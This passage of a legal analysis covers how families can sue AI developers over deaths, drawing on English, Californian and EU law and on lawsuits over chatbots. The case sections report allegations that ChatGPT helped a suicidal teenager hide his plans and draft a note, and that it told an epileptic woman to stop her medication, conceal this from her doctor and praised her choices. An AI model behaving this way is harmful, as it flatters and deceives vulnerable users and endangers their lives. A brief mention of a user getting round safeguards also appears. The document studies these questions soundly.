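Arbitration clauses are harder, because they change where the claim is heard but don't abolish it. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause in a consumer contract is automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000. That would cover parents who can recover only funeral costs. For larger claims, a judge must apply a general fairness test, and a clause that forces a bereaved family into a private hearing in San Francisco seems unlikely to pass.

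The clause also might not bind the relatives, since they never signed it. The company could argue that because the user could not have sued in court, his family cannot either. But an arbitration clause probably just lets a defendant ask the court to pause a case, without removing the right to damages on which the family's claim depends.

### The same terms in California

Waivers are a greater threat to families' claims in California, although those claims are in theory independent of the dead person's. In *Madison v Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old signed a release before a scuba-diving course and drowned during it. The Court of Appeal held that the release defeated his parents' claim. They were suing in their own right, but he had agreed in advance to take the risk of the organisers' negligence, so the organisers had not wronged him.

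In California, a release the victim signed before the accident can bind the family, but a settlement the victim signed afterwards does not. In England, if a business's negligence caused the death, the settlement binds the family and the earlier release does not.

However, a Californian waiver cannot cover fraud or deliberate injury, and in *City of Santa Barbara v Superior Court* (2007) the state's Supreme Court held that a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to escape strict liability to a consumer injured by a defective product. Families therefore have a strong reason to argue that a chatbot is a product, though whether it is one is a separate dispute.

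Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets a minor cancel most contracts, and if the minor dies, the heirs or personal representative can do it instead. The parents of a 16-year-old who died can therefore try to cancel the terms he accepted, including the arbitration clause.

The parents of an adult cannot, and the clause may then send one of their claims to arbitration while the other stays in court. Whoever brings the survival claim takes over the dead person's rights and is normally bound by their agreement to arbitrate. Relatives bringing a wrongful-death claim usually are not bound, because they did not agree to it. *Ruiz v Podolsky* (2010) made an exception for medical malpractice, where a patient's agreement with a doctor can bind the family. In *Holland v Silverscreen Healthcare* (2025), the state's Supreme Court limited that exception to claims about professional negligence in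 medical care.

The split could cost the family a lot of money, because punitive damages are available only in the survival claim, which a company can move to a private tribunal more easily than the wrongful-death claim.

Many parents who sue a chatbot company will have used the chatbot themselves, so the company could also argue that the terms they accepted require them to arbitrate. In 2024 Disney argued that a widower suing in Florida over his wife's death after a restaurant meal had to arbitrate his claim, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after a public outcry. A chatbot company would have to persuade a judge that a contract about one person's use of a chatbot covers someone else's death.

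### When the person who died took their own life

Several of the chatbot claims concern suicide. Even if the user signed nothing important, the company can argue that the death was the user's own choice. A free and deliberate decision by the victim is often an intervening act, which breaks the legal link between the defendant's wrong and the harm. Two families have overcome this argument in the House of Lords, for different reasons.

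*Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999) concerned Martin Lynch, who killed himself in a police cell. The officers knew he was a suicide risk, although a doctor had examined him and found no mental illness. His partner sued under the Fatal Accidents Act. The police admitted they owed Lynch a duty to prevent him from killing himself and had been careless, but argued that his decision broke the causal link between their carelessness and his death.

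A majority of the Lords rejected this. They reasoned that a duty to guard against a particular act would be worthless if the act itself were a complete defence to a claim for breaching that duty. Lord Hoffmann stressed that such duties are very unusual, because the law normally leaves adults of sound mind to look after themselves. Lord Hobhouse dissented because he thought Lynch's own free choice had caused his death.

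In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords unanimously found for the widow of Thomas Corr, who took his own life almost six years after an accident at work. A machine at a vehicle factory had struck him on the head in 1996 and nearly killed him, and he developed post-traumatic stress and then severe depression. His employer accepted blame for the accident and the depression but denied liability for the death. Lord Bingham held that the suicide was not a "voluntary, informed decision" by an adult of sound mind. Depression caused by his employer had impaired Corr's ability to make such a decision.

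A family suing over a chatbot could try either argument. To rely on *Corr*, it would have to show that the chatbot caused the user's mental illness or made it significantly worse. This is easiest if the user was mentally well at first and became ill after months of conversation, and much harder if he was already suicidal when he opened an account.

Under *Reeves*, the user need not have been ill, but the family would have to show that the company owed a duty to protect him from himself. Police and hospitals can owe this duty because they know about the danger and control the person's surroundings. A chatbot company controls only one part of the user's surroundings, the conversation, which it can change or end. However, it may have a record of every message in which he mentioned suicide.

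California's approach is similar but a little stricter. In *Tate v Canonica* (1960), the Court of Appeal held that a negligent defendant can be liable for a suicide if the negligence caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself, the suicide was an intervening act. The court was more generous to families when the defendant had inflicted the distress on purpose. *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988) is less helpful to families, because the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had been advising. A chatbot company can compare itself to the counsellors, but unlike the company, they had not designed a product and sold it to millions of people.

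### Reducing the damages for the dead person's fault

Until 1945, a victim in England who was even slightly to blame for an accident generally recovered nothing, and neither did his family. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 replaced this rule with a reduction in damages based on the victim's share of the responsibility, which the judge decides. Under section 5 of the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, the family's damages fall by the same proportion.

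The table applies this to two of the earlier examples, the mother of 40 (counting only lost support and bereavement) and the 16-year-old schoolboy.

| Dead person's share of the fault | Mother of 40 | Schoolboy of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | £677,120 | £20,120 |
| 25 per cent | £507,840 | £15,090 |
| 50 per cent | £338,560 | £10,060 |

Suicide can also reduce the damages. In *Reeves* the Lords held Lynch and the police equally responsible and halved the damages. The trial judge had put Lynch's share at 100 per cent, which would have left his partner with nothing. In *Corr* the Lords made no reduction, but they disagreed about why. Lord Bingham did not think Corr was to blame for the effects of an illness his employer had caused. Lord Scott would have deducted 20 per cent. Others thought a reduction might be right in some cases, depending on how far the illness had affected the person's judgment.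 An English judge deciding a chatbot case would therefore have a good deal of freedom over any reduction.

Courts judge a child's conduct by the standard of an ordinary child of the same age, not a careful adult, so a 13-year-old who trusts a chatbot too much may bear no blame.

If a father's own negligence contributed to his daughter's death, a court can reduce his damages without reducing her mother's.

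California reduces damages in the same way, even under strict product liability. Its Supreme Court established this in *Daly v General Motors* (1978), a claim by the family of a driver thrown from his car after its door opened in a crash. Families can lose more money there because awards for a child's death can be much larger. If a teenager were found 30 per cent responsible for his own death, his parents would lose about £6,000 in England, but $3 million of a $10 million verdict in California.

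### Raine v OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. According to their complaint, ChatGPT later gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt and helped him draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

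The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and a survival claim. The defendants are several OpenAI companies, their chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors.

OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. It also said that he had looked for information elsewhere, got round the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and told ChatGPT that people he trusted ignored his cries for help.

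OpenAI also relied on its terms. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* quotes the company's argument that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The terms prohibited seeking advice about self-harm, required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and told users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of facts. Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

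The terms look like the weakest part of this defence. In England they could not exclude liability for negligence, and in California Adam's parents can try to cancel them because he was a minor. OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that his use was unforeseeable, because it estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adam's efforts to get round the safeguards could still count towards his share of the fault.

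Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious problem for his parents because they make it harder to argue, as in *Corr*, that the chatbot caused his illness. But a boy with a long history of such thoughts is hard to describe as making a free and informed choice, and if he told ChatGPT about them, OpenAI's systems had the information that would support a duty like the one in *Reeves*. The 100 referrals to help are evidence that the company took care, but also that its product had detected the danger and continued the conversation.

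No published ruling appears to have decided these questions. In January 2026 a judge heard a request to manage the California claims against OpenAI together, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which covers twelve cases. He also paused the cases, including any further challenges to the legal basis of the claims, until a coordinating judge took over. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all their cases, so a ruling on misuse or suicide in one could affect many families.

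Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the claimants, filed four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expects them to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI also faces a state claim over his mother's death. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to put the federal case on hold because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the suicide.

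### The claim over Bowen Wan's death

Bowen Wan was 31, lived in Seattle and had epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 27 October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) sets out their allegations. Wan had learned that Amazon was eliminating her job, and she worried that her seizure medication was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. In January ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan to stop taking it over about 25 days, then advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment later that month. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her decision.

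She had seizures as she reduced the dose, and ChatGPT allegedly told her that her symptoms were part of recovery, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026). She died in February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI withdrew that model, GPT-4o, the day after the date given for her death. The withdrawal does not answer the claim, which depends on how the model behaved while she was using it.

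Wan did not intend to die, so OpenAI cannot use the suicide argument. If she had survived a seizure with a brain injury, she could have sued on the same allegations, so the derivative condition would probably not stop her family from claiming in England. The dispute would be about how much of the fault was hers. OpenAI could argue that an adult who stops taking a prescribed drug, hides this from her doctor and refuses a test is largely responsible for the result. WPXI reports that *The New York Times* found ChatGPT had occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them.

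Her parents have a good reply if they can prove their allegation that the chatbot recommended or praised some of the conduct that looks careless. A court should be slow to blame her for following the advice that her parents are suing over. According to the logs, she asked ChatGPT about her concerns with the plan at least 158 times. That could be evidence that she knew the plan was risky, or equally that she was trying to be careful but asking the wrong source.

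Her parents have a weaker position on the contract than the Raines because she was an adult. If she accepted OpenAI's American terms and did not opt out of arbitration, the company could try to send her estate's claim to a private tribunal. Her parents could argue that their own wrongful-death claim should stay in court. They also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. That allegation should not make the *Ruiz* exception apply to them, because the exception rests on a statute about licensed health-care providers.

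## What wrong can a family hold against an AI developer?

A family suing an AI developer must show a wrong that the person who died could have sued over, usually negligence or strict product liability. Adam Raine's parents are relying on both in California, but an English family might have only one. They could try either if a self-driving taxi killed their son, but if a chatbot on his phone led to his death, the usual view is that they would have to prove negligence.

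English judges have decided very few cases about harm caused by AI. The fullest guide to what they might do is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and academics. It concluded that existing English law can deal with these harms without liability rules specific to AI. The statement does not bind the courts, but Whittaker, a solicitor who advised on it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that they have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Families will not necessarily win under existing law, however, and on several points the taskforce's reasoning favours developers.

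### Why a family cannot sue the AI system

An AI system is not a legal person. It cannot own money or owe anyone a duty, so the family must sue a company or a human being. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving grandson that he could apply for a bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline denied responsibility, and a tribunal in British Columbia understood it to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. Even if Parliament made AI systems legal persons, a judgment against one would be worthless to a widow unless the system also had money or insurance.

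Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work. It made a Victorian railway pay when a signalman's carelessness killed a passenger. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a company can be vicariously liable only for the wrong of another person who is also liable. Software is not a person, so if software set the signals, the family would have to prove that people at the railway or the developer were careless when they built, chose, tested or supervised the system. The railway might therefore escape liability for a mistake that it would have had to pay for if a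 signalman had made it.

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) goes further than the taskforce and says that American courts could plausibly extend their version of vicarious liability to AI agents that act for a designer or user. This would stop a company from gaining a legal advantage by replacing staff with software. To decide whether an AI agent had been careless, judges could ask whether a human who did the same thing in the same job would have been.

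English law partly fills the gap with "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation still owes after handing the work to someone else. Hospitals owe such duties to their patients, and employers to their staff. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care that the trust took on. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, this applies even if the trust itself took every reasonable step.

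The outcome is less clear if the developer was careful too. The leading modern case, *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), concerned a schoolgirl who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable for any negligence by the contractors, but did not make it liable for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

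### Who owes a duty of care?

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords freed consumers from the need for a contract, which had defeated the coach driver in *Winterbottom*. A woman said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer, and the Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care if it sends out its products with no reasonable possibility that anyone will inspect them on the way. An opaque, sealed bottle easily met that condition, but it matters a good deal for AI because many foundation models reach the public through another company.

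Deployers are usually the easiest defendants to sue. A radiologist who uses AI to read a scan owes the patient the same duty as one who reads it unaided. Hospitals can also owe a duty of care in what they tell people at the front desk. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within half an hour. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the hospital liable, and the result would probably be the same if a chatbot had given him that information.

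The taskforce thought that an application developer could also owe a duty to a patient it never met. For example, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists interpret scans may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect and that would cause harm. Radiologists can check the tool's output, but this does little to protect patients if they cannot see the errors. The taskforce cited *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which a woman's breast implant ruptured and the Supreme Court of Canada held the manufacturer liable because it had not adequately warned her surgeon of the risk.

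A foundation-model developer is less exposed because a general-purpose model has so many uses that a family may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that led to the death. The developer may also have been entitled to expect the next company to test the model before building a product on it. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* reports that, under the taskforce's draft, a foundation-model developer was unlikely to owe a duty where both someone used its model for an unforeseeable purpose and a company further down the chain had not tested it enough.

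*Evans v Triplex Safety Glass* (1936) is a precedent for this caution. A car windscreen shattered without warning a year after the owner bought the car. He sued the glass manufacturer and lost, partly because the car manufacturer could have inspected the windscreen and might have strained it during fitting.

In the earlier example of a hospital triage tool, suppose that the application developer never checked how the tool ranked patients with chest pain. The company that trained the underlying model would have a good defence against a claim by a dead patient's family. That defence would be much weaker if the company had advertised the model for use in emergency departments, or if its own tests had shown that the model underrated chest pain and it had told nobody.

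The taskforce's reasoning protects a company that supplies a model to others much better than one that runs its own chatbot. OpenAI built ChatGPT on its own model and offers it directly to the public, so it cannot say that another company should have tested the product. It would also struggle to call Bowen Wan's use unforeseeable, since people obviously ask chatbots about their medicines. Foreseeability alone will not always create a duty, especially a duty to protect an adult from suicide. But the argument that a general-purpose model has too many uses to predict gets weaker once millions of people use it for a particular purpose.

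A company might also argue that it supplied only words. English courts have imposed duties of care for words that lead to physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

Some critics think the present law is too lenient on model developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) concluded that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often poorer and less able to prevent harm. A&O Shearman describes application developers as the "squeezed middle", because they may owe money to the people their product harms without being able to recover it from the model's developer. A contract between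 two companies does not remove a family's negligence claim, but it can determine which company ends up paying.

The taskforce suggested that an application developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to address risks of harm. It relied on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), where the Court of Appeal found it arguable that people who controlled bitcoin software owed duties to an owner who had lost access to its coins. A&O Shearman worries that companies might avoid liability by not updating dangerous software, but thinks this incentive is probably weak. A company that withholds an update risks breaching any duty it already owes, and more people may be hurt and sue. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers seems to face even less risk of taking on a new duty by updating it, because it controls the product every day whether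 it issues updates or not.

### What counts as carelessness?

Reasonable care does not require a guarantee of safety. Courts would probably look at industry guidance and hear from experts. According to Mandagere, they might also ask which AI the company tested and deployed, whether it took reasonable steps to choose the model, and whether it should have used AI for the task at all.

Machine learning makes this harder because developers don't write most of the system's behaviour line by line, so there may be no faulty line of code. The taskforce expects courts to look instead at what data the developer used for training and how it tested the outputs. A negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure very difficult to predict.

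Liability will depend largely on how precisely the company needed to predict the failure. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts "of the kind in question" were unforeseeable. No developer could have predicted the exact sentences ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, but one could easily have predicted that a chatbot designed to be agreeable might at some point agree with a suicidal teenager.

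Older cases suggest that the broader description is right. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole and it exploded, burning him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable.

Negligence also has a weakness that an article in Noema describes. A developer that does all the standard fine-tuning, evaluations and red-teaming (getting testers to try to make the model misbehave) is unlikely to be liable for what happens next, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. The article discusses a fraudster who gets around the safeguards, and a judge might be less forgiving if the victim was a child using the product. But the article is right that a family will find it harder to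 prove carelessness if every large developer releases models with the same known fault.

Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two American tugs lost their barges in a storm. Their crews would have heard about the storm if they had had working radios, but few tug owners supplied them at the time. The court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In a family's claim over a chatbot, the equivalent of the radio might be an age check or a rule that ends certain conversations. Evidence that the company had tested such a measure and rejected it to keep users engaged would greatly help the family's case.

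Deployers may also face claims for not using AI. A&O Shearman mentions the taskforce's example of a radiologist who misses a cancer that an AI system could have detected. If competent radiologists would normally have used the system, the patient's family could have a claim against the hospital.

### Strict liability, if the software is in something solid

A claim under the 1976 Act requires a "wrongful act, neglect or default". Under section 6 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a death caused by a defective product counts as the result of the producer's wrongful act, neglect or default if the producer is liable for it under the 1987 Act. The widow of a man killed by a defective warehouse robot can therefore bring a dependants' claim without showing that anyone was careless, and the ordinary rules on who can claim and how much still apply.

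She must still show that the robot was a "product", which the 1987 Act defines as goods or electricity, including components. A robot is clearly goods, and the software inside it is a component. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that an AI system consisting only of software is unlikely to count as a product.

This view rests on English judges' traditional treatment of goods as things one can touch. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), Sir Iain Glidewell said that a disk carrying a faulty program could be defective goods, but that the program by itself was not goods. Under that distinction, the same fatal error might lead to strict liability if the program came on a disk but not if the customer downloaded it. In 2018 the Court of Appeal also held that downloaded software was not goods under the rules that protect commercial agents, but the EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view in the same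 case in 2021. Neither court was deciding a product liability claim.

Lambert's *Is social media a defective product?* describes a growing debate over whether online platforms already qualify as products under the 1987 Act. A family could argue that a product need not be solid, because the Act's definition includes electricity. But a developer could reply that Parliament thought it necessary to mention electricity and did not mention software, which suggests that software is not covered.

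The gap produces strange results. An AI model might give two patients the same dangerous advice about a medicine, one through a bedside robot and the other through a website. The first patient's family could at least try a strict liability claim, but the second patient's would probably have to prove negligence.

### The Law Commission's proposals

On 8 October 2026, in its first full review of product liability for nearly fifty years, the Law Commission proposed to close this gap. Its *Product liability* consultation would define "product" to include software and AI systems, whether they come inside a physical object or over the internet. The definition would also cover the design features of social media and other online platforms, and a download would count as a supply. If Parliament kept section 6, these changes would apply to dependants' claims automatically.

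The Commission also proposed a clearer framework for deciding when a product is defective. Under the 1987 Act, a product is defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". Courts must take into account matters such as its marketing, its warnings, how people are likely to use it and when the producer supplied it, but judges have disagreed about what else they can consider.

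In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. For part of the period no test could have detected the virus, but Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. It did not matter whether the authority could have avoided the infection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), part of an artificial hip had broken inside a patient about three years after his operation. Mr Justice Hickinbottom took a more flexible approach, in which he thought a court could consider the benefits of a design and whether a safer one was practicable, and he found that the hip was not defective.

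This disagreement could decide a chatbot case. Under *A*, parents could argue that everyone is entitled to expect a chatbot not to help a 16-year-old plan his suicide. The company could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows how to prevent every such conversation. Under *Wilkes*, the company could point out that stricter safeguards would also block harmless or helpful conversations. The parents would then want to show that a practicable safeguard would have made the chatbot safer without making it much less useful.

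Other parts of the consultation could help families, including a presumption of defect in cases that are exceptionally hard to prove and a new framework for psychiatric harm. The framework could matter when a family says a chatbot made someone mentally ill before they died.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Legislation would take longer, and the history of the Commission's 1999 report on wrongful death suggests that it may never be passed. *Tightening the net* (Sheridan, 2026) says that a separate government consultation on product safety might lead to another strict liability claim.

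### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has already changed its law. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and defines products to include software, updates and AI, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* notes. The directive applies whether the customer downloads the software or uses it on the company's servers, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects in the product.

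The directive also updates the idea of a defect. A court must consider what safety a person is entitled to expect, whether the product can go on learning after its release, how it interacts with other products, and the needs of the people it is meant for. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after selling it, the court also considers how safe it was after the sale. The company can therefore be liable for an update that makes its chatbot more dangerous, or for failing to provide one needed to keep it safe.

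Under the directive, a better product does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so Bowen Wan's parents could not win just by showing that OpenAI replaced the model she had used.

The directive covers software but not information, and it is unclear which of these a chatbot's answer is. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that bad medical advice is also just information. A family would reply that a chatbot is a machine for producing answers, so dangerous answers are a sign that it is unsafe. The family's view seems better,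 because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude much of the harm they are likely to do.

Relatives' compensation still depends partly on national law. The directive covers death and requires compensation for the resulting financial losses, but it doesn't list dependants and lets each country decide how to calculate damages. It allows compensation for non-financial loss only if national law does. Germany's existing product liability statute, for example, lets people recover support that the dead person had a legal duty to provide. An English court, following *Franklin*, can also compensate for voluntary help.

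Each country must also put the directive into its own law. The German government approved a bill for this in December 2025. Northern Ireland, which still follows some EU product rules after Brexit, is due to adopt the directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A family in Belfast could then have a strict liability claim over a chatbot that a family in Liverpool would not have. If a country misses the deadline, a family normally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, although the country's courts must try to interpret existing law consistently with it.

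Products on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update can be a substantial modification. AI companies change their products so often that the chatbots now in use may not stay under the old rules for long.

### Garcia v Character Technologies

American courts hold commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from products that are defective in their design, manufacture or accompanying information. A federal court in Florida considered whether an AI chatbot is a product in the case of Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and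 Google, where both men had worked.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. She assumed the allegations were true and decided only whether they gave Garcia a case to argue.

The judge held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" within it. This let Garcia claim, for instance, that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. The distinction is easy to apply to an age check but harder to apply to a model trained to sound like a person in love, because a lawyer for the family would call that a design choice and a lawyer for the company would call it expression.

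The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbot says. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most chatbots.) The company could raise the argument again later with more evidence. The argument had some merit, since people choose what to train a model on and how it should talk, and courts have protected other speech that reaches the public through a machine.

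Google had not sold the app, but the judge accepted that it could be liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google and that Google had helped to integrate it into the app. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrong, because Garcia alleged that Google's own staff had warned about the technology's dangers. The judge's view is harsher on model suppliers than the UK taskforce's, but it depended on Google's unusually close relationship with Character.AI. A developer that only sells access to its model could argue that it had no part in designing the customer's product.

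The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them personally. The judge let Garcia gather evidence on that question, so the claims against them continued, but the judge did not rule that a founder is responsible for what his company's chatbot does.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other judges do not have to follow it, and earlier cases differ on what counts as a product. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product. The same court said that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that software might be too. In 2023 a California state judge ruled that social media platforms were not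 products but let negligence claims against them continue. A month later a federal judge in the same state refused to treat a platform as a whole and considered its features separately. The coordinated cases against OpenAI are in the California state courts, where Judge Conway's ruling may at most be persuasive.

By November 2026, courts had not settled whether an AI system is a product. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University notes that the same gambling app was a product in one American state but not in another. She also sees a problem that would remain even if every court called AI a product. The law tests the condition of a product, such as a cracked wheel or a missing guard, but it tests the behaviour of people. An AI system behaves differently from one conversation to the next, so a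 judge may have to decide how it should have behaved before finding it defective. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make AI systems products under federal law, but it would not settle how to judge their behaviour.

### The argument over strict liability

Developers have a serious argument against strict liability: a lawsuit covers only the harm their product has done. A chatbot might persuade nine people to see a doctor and give a tenth man advice that kills him. The company would have to compensate his family but would earn almost nothing extra for helping the other nine. If the bill were large enough, the company might stop the chatbot from discussing illness or suicide at all, and some people would lose useful help. The Law Commission has to take this kind of concern into account because, as Freshfields notes, its terms of reference require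 it to consider promoting innovation.

However, the family must still prove a defect under strict product liability, so a company does not have to pay for every death connected with its product. Under the approach in *Wilkes*, a court can also weigh a design's benefits. These limits answer much of the developers' argument, but they also make strict liability more like negligence. Even so, a family does not have to prove what the company knew or should have known, which is usually the hardest thing for an outsider to find out.

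Developers can also argue that the deployer is better placed to prevent harm. A hospital knows its patients and can have a nurse check a triage tool's decisions, while the model's developer may not know that the tool exists. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues instead that providers should bear more of the liability in such cases, because they know how they tested a system and what data they trained it on, and may not pass this on. Both arguments are right about some deaths. A hospital that switches off a tool's warnings is more to blame than the developer, but a hospital cannot check for a fault that only the developer's test results would reveal.

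The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) adds that courts will struggle to decide how much care is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly and that developers understand better than judges do. It therefore recommends strict liability for general-purpose AI. This would not remove the difficulty entirely, since judges would still need some understanding of what chatbots can do to decide how safe the public is entitled to expect them to be.

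Finally, developers say it is unfair to hold them liable for failures nobody could have predicted. The 1987 Act already gives producers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for a producer of such products to be expected to discover the defect. The EU directive has a similar defence but lets member states restrict it. The defence may be less useful to AI companies than it looks. In *A v National Blood Authority*, the judge held that it did not cover a danger producers already knew about, even if they could not find out which bags of blood were infected. Chatbot companies have similarly warned users for years that some conversations will go wrong, though they cannot tell in advance which ones.

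## How can a family prove that an AI system caused the death?

Even if a company was careless or its product was defective, the family must prove that this caused the death. Courts start with the but-for test, in which they decide whether the person would have died without the defendant's wrong. In England the family must show that the person would probably have lived. This is usually easy when a lorry has hit a pedestrian, but much harder when the wrong was a mistake by hospital software and the patient was already ill.

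Suppose the 40-year-old mother from the earlier examples arrives at an emergency department at six in the evening with a fever, a racing pulse and some confusion. These are signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors try to treat within an hour. The hospital's AI triage tool ranks her as routine, a nurse accepts the ranking, and no doctor sees her until eleven. She dies the next day. Her family's claim for lost support and bereavement is worth £677,120 if it succeeds.

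A similar claim failed in *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969). A hospital casualty department negligently sent home a man with stomach pains and sickness, and he died later that day of arsenic poisoning. Stewarts' *Causation* (2021) explains that his widow lost because he would have died even with prompt treatment.

The mother's family would have to prove that the tool would have ranked her as urgent if the company had taken proper care, that staff would then have treated her sooner, and that earlier treatment would have saved her. English courts treat a past fact as certain once it is more likely than not. If a judge thought each of the three was 75 per cent likely, the family would normally win, even though the chance that all three were true would be only about 42 per cent if they were independent of one another.

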